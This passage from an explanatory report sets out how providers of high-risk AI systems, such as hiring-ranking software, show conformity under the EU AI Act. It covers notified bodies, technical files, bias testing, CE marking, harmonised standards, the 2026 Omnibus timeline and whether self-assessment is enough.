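Article 43 of the Act sets out two routes for the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system and issues a first-party declaration. Under the other route, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical file. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

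The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 43* and, for regulated products, on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

| System | Route |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider's choice if it has fully applied harmonised standards (official European standards for meeting the Act); otherwise a notified body |
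| All other Annex III uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and courts | Internal control |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, often with a notified body, which also checks the AI requirements |

Many high-risk systems therefore need no third-party assessment. A hiring vendor can't choose the notified-body route, although it could also pay for a private audit. Verma and colleagues include hiring among the areas in which notified bodies evaluate AI systems, but Article 43 contradicts this. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

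A notified body has more access than most of the assessors in earlier sections. Under Annex VII, it can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. It also keeps auditing the provider's quality management system after issuing a certificate.

Providers normally choose and pay their notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in SOC 2. The Omnibus made an exception for certain systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, mainly those in which one corporate group develops both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission chooses the notified body, but the provider still pays. An ordinary notified body would score 2 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale for who controls the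 auditor. One chosen by the Commission would come closer to a 3, which also requires that someone other than the provider pay.

### The technical file

Providers on either route must compile a technical file before they sell the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine kinds of information to include, shown here with examples for the ranking software.

| Contents | Example |
| --- | --- |
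| General description: purpose, versions, hardware, user interface and instructions | "Ranks applicants for office jobs", version 4.2 |
| Development: design choices, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests and cybersecurity | Where the past applications came from and who labelled them; signed and dated test reports |
| Performance and control: abilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups and sources of discrimination | Error rates for women and men; a warning about career breaks |
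| Why the performance metrics suit the system | Reasons for reporting missed qualified applicants as well as overall accuracy |
| Risk management | The risk of rejecting older applicants, and the measures against it |
| Changes during the system's life | A log of retrained models |
| Standards applied, or other solutions where there are none | The vendor's own method for testing bias |
| The declaration of conformity | A copy |
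| Monitoring after sale | Monthly selection rates from customers |

The technical documentation must cover the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, under which a vendor could report only an overall score. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, so inventing a test afterwards would mean falsifying a document. A commercial guide, *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, advises companies to assemble the technical file during development. A vendor that starts after the product is finished may find that nobody recorded why the team chose its training data.

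Buyers have no general right to see the file. The provider has to show it to authorities, and national bodies that enforce equality law can request it from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale.

### Examining data for bias

Under *Article 10* of the AI Act, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must represent the people on whom customers will use the system, and take account of the setting. A vendor with data only on American sales jobs would have trouble meeting this requirement for a university in Vienna.

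Article 10 doesn't set a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. A vendor that finds an impact ratio of 0.7 can't ignore it, but the Act doesn't specify whether 0.7 is too low or how far the vendor has to raise it. EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold like the American four-fifths rule either.

To test for bias, a vendor may also need data that EU privacy law specially protects, which includes data on race, religion and health but not sex or age. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use the protected data to find and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be adequate. Article 4a also lets employers and providers of other AI systems use protected data for this purpose, but does not require them to test for bias.

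The Act's safeguards for protected data could make outside checks harder. A vendor must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a later assessor may be unable to repeat the test. The Act also bars other parties from accessing the data. Taken literally, that ban would stop the vendor from giving data on applicants' race to an independent auditor, who would need it to calculate the ratios that New York City requires. The vendor could run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the vendor's data.

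### What the employer learns

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires that deployers, the organisations that use a system, get enough information to interpret its output and use it properly. For the ranking software, the instructions must cover its purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could make it less accurate or put people's rights at risk, and how staff can oversee it.

The instructions must give the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A vendor could argue that recruiters need only the overall accuracy, even though its technical file contains error rates for women and men. A university should therefore ask for the group results before it buys, as it would in a questionnaire.

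Verma and colleagues note that the Act has no specific rules or techniques for achieving explainability. A score shown with three contributing factors might be enough, or an authority might expect more.

The employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. This duty comes from articles other than Article 13, which doesn't require the vendor to tell applicants anything. Someone significantly affected by a decision can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. New York City requires notice too, but not an explanation of the individual result.

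### From the first test to the CE marking

The ranking software's vendor would go through six steps:

1. It sets up a quality management system, with procedures for design, testing, data and incidents.
2. It tests the software and compiles the technical file.
3. It carries out internal control. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, this means verifying the quality management system and examining the file against the Act's requirements. The vendor also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match the file.
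4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the product's compliance. It has to keep the declaration for ten years.
5. It adds the CE marking, the letters that manufacturers also put on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. Software can carry the marking in digital form.
6. It registers itself and the product in the EU database.

Annex VI doesn't require the person who does the third step to be independent of the developers. If that person finds that three of 12 test versions never had a bias test, the vendor may decide that the other nine are enough and sign the declaration. An outsider would find out only if an authority asked for the records.

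For many products, the CE marking is the manufacturer's own claim, though shoppers often take it for a certificate. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its four-digit number follows the letters. Under the AI Act, the marking on hiring software will have no such number, so a buyer can tell that no notified body has approved it.

### When the vendor has to start again

A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Adding scoring of video interviews would almost certainly require a new assessment. If the software keeps learning from new applications, changes the vendor specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

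This exception is practical because nobody could repeat the procedure after every small update, but it gives the vendor some leeway. An authority could check a plan such as "We retrain each month and release the model only if the impact ratio stays above 0.8", whereas "We improve the model as new data arrive" would cover almost anything. The Commission has planned guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how specific such plans must be.

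A customer that substantially modifies the software, such as a university that retrains it on its own hiring decisions, can become the provider and need its own conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor then has to supply documentation, disclose known failures and give the customer technical access for testing.

### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The Act's requirements are too general to work as criteria. For instance, it requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how a vendor should measure this. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to fill in such details. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then checks whether a finished standard reflects the law and, if so, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal.

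Once a harmonised standard's reference is published in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers that follow the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Authorities need evidence to conclude otherwise. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act because the standard is not listed in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act. The certificate also covers the organisation, whereas most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to a particular system. A certified vendor can reuse its risk assessments and test records in the technical file, but it still has to complete the Act's conformity assessment procedure.

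### Where things stood in late 2026

The rules for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III were originally due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, because standards and the designation of national authorities were late.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful uses |
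| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch its ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers without an assessment. Few vendors leave their software unchanged for long, but the exemption gives them a reason to rush a product to market and perhaps to delay improving it.

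EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, seems to be the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems in place so far. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. A vendor that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its data are representative and its software accurate enough.

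The European committee on AI standards has published 18 documents and is developing 35 more, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so the number is a poor measure of readiness for the Act. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft open for comment in May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027, according to iTeh's *prEN 18282*.

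The delay matters most for biometrics. Until harmonised standards cover the requirements for the system itself, providers of emotion recognition software, such as that used in the Austrian trial, would have to use a notified body.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to speed up standard-setting by letting drafts skip the final vote if national members approve them at the earlier comment stage. Any comments from that stage are then left for the next version, so a standard could take effect with known faults. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked for more openness about how these bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, because the people who write the standards will decide much of what a bias test has to involve.

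It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cited delays in designating them. The final Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also check AI requirements if they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation. The Omnibus's preamble limits this power to 18 months, so it would expire about six months before the rules for those products begin. Unless member states process the applications quickly, manufacturers may have nobody to assess their products.

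### Should providers assess themselves?

The most practical argument for internal control is that there are too few assessors. If 20 notified bodies could each handle 50 systems a year, assessing 5,000 Annex III systems would take five years, and some would need a new assessment before the first round ended. Small vendors would probably wait longest and struggle most with the cost.

Providers also know their systems better than outsiders do and have reason to be honest about them. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. New York City's penalties are much smaller. Using an outside assessor doesn't guarantee a proper check, as the Delve allegations suggest.

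A provider that assesses its own product has an interest in passing it, and without a harmonised standard on bias, it can choose the test. The developers of the Austrian emotion recogniser accepted a large accuracy gap for older people even though they had no sales at stake. Buyers can't easily check the result because they see the declaration of conformity and the CE marking but not the evidence.

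The threat of a fine deters vendors only if authorities check for violations. If European authorities wait for complaints, as New York's regulator did, a careless vendor of hiring software will run little risk of a fine. Random checks would increase that risk. If one technical file in ten had a serious defect, an authority that examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the defective files. It could also rerun a few of the bias tests, which would cost much less than sending every product to a notified body.

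Under Article 43, the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses without a new law, though Parliament or the member states could object. The Commission must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Random checks would provide evidence about internal control, but authorities can't start them for hiring tools until the rules apply in December 2027.
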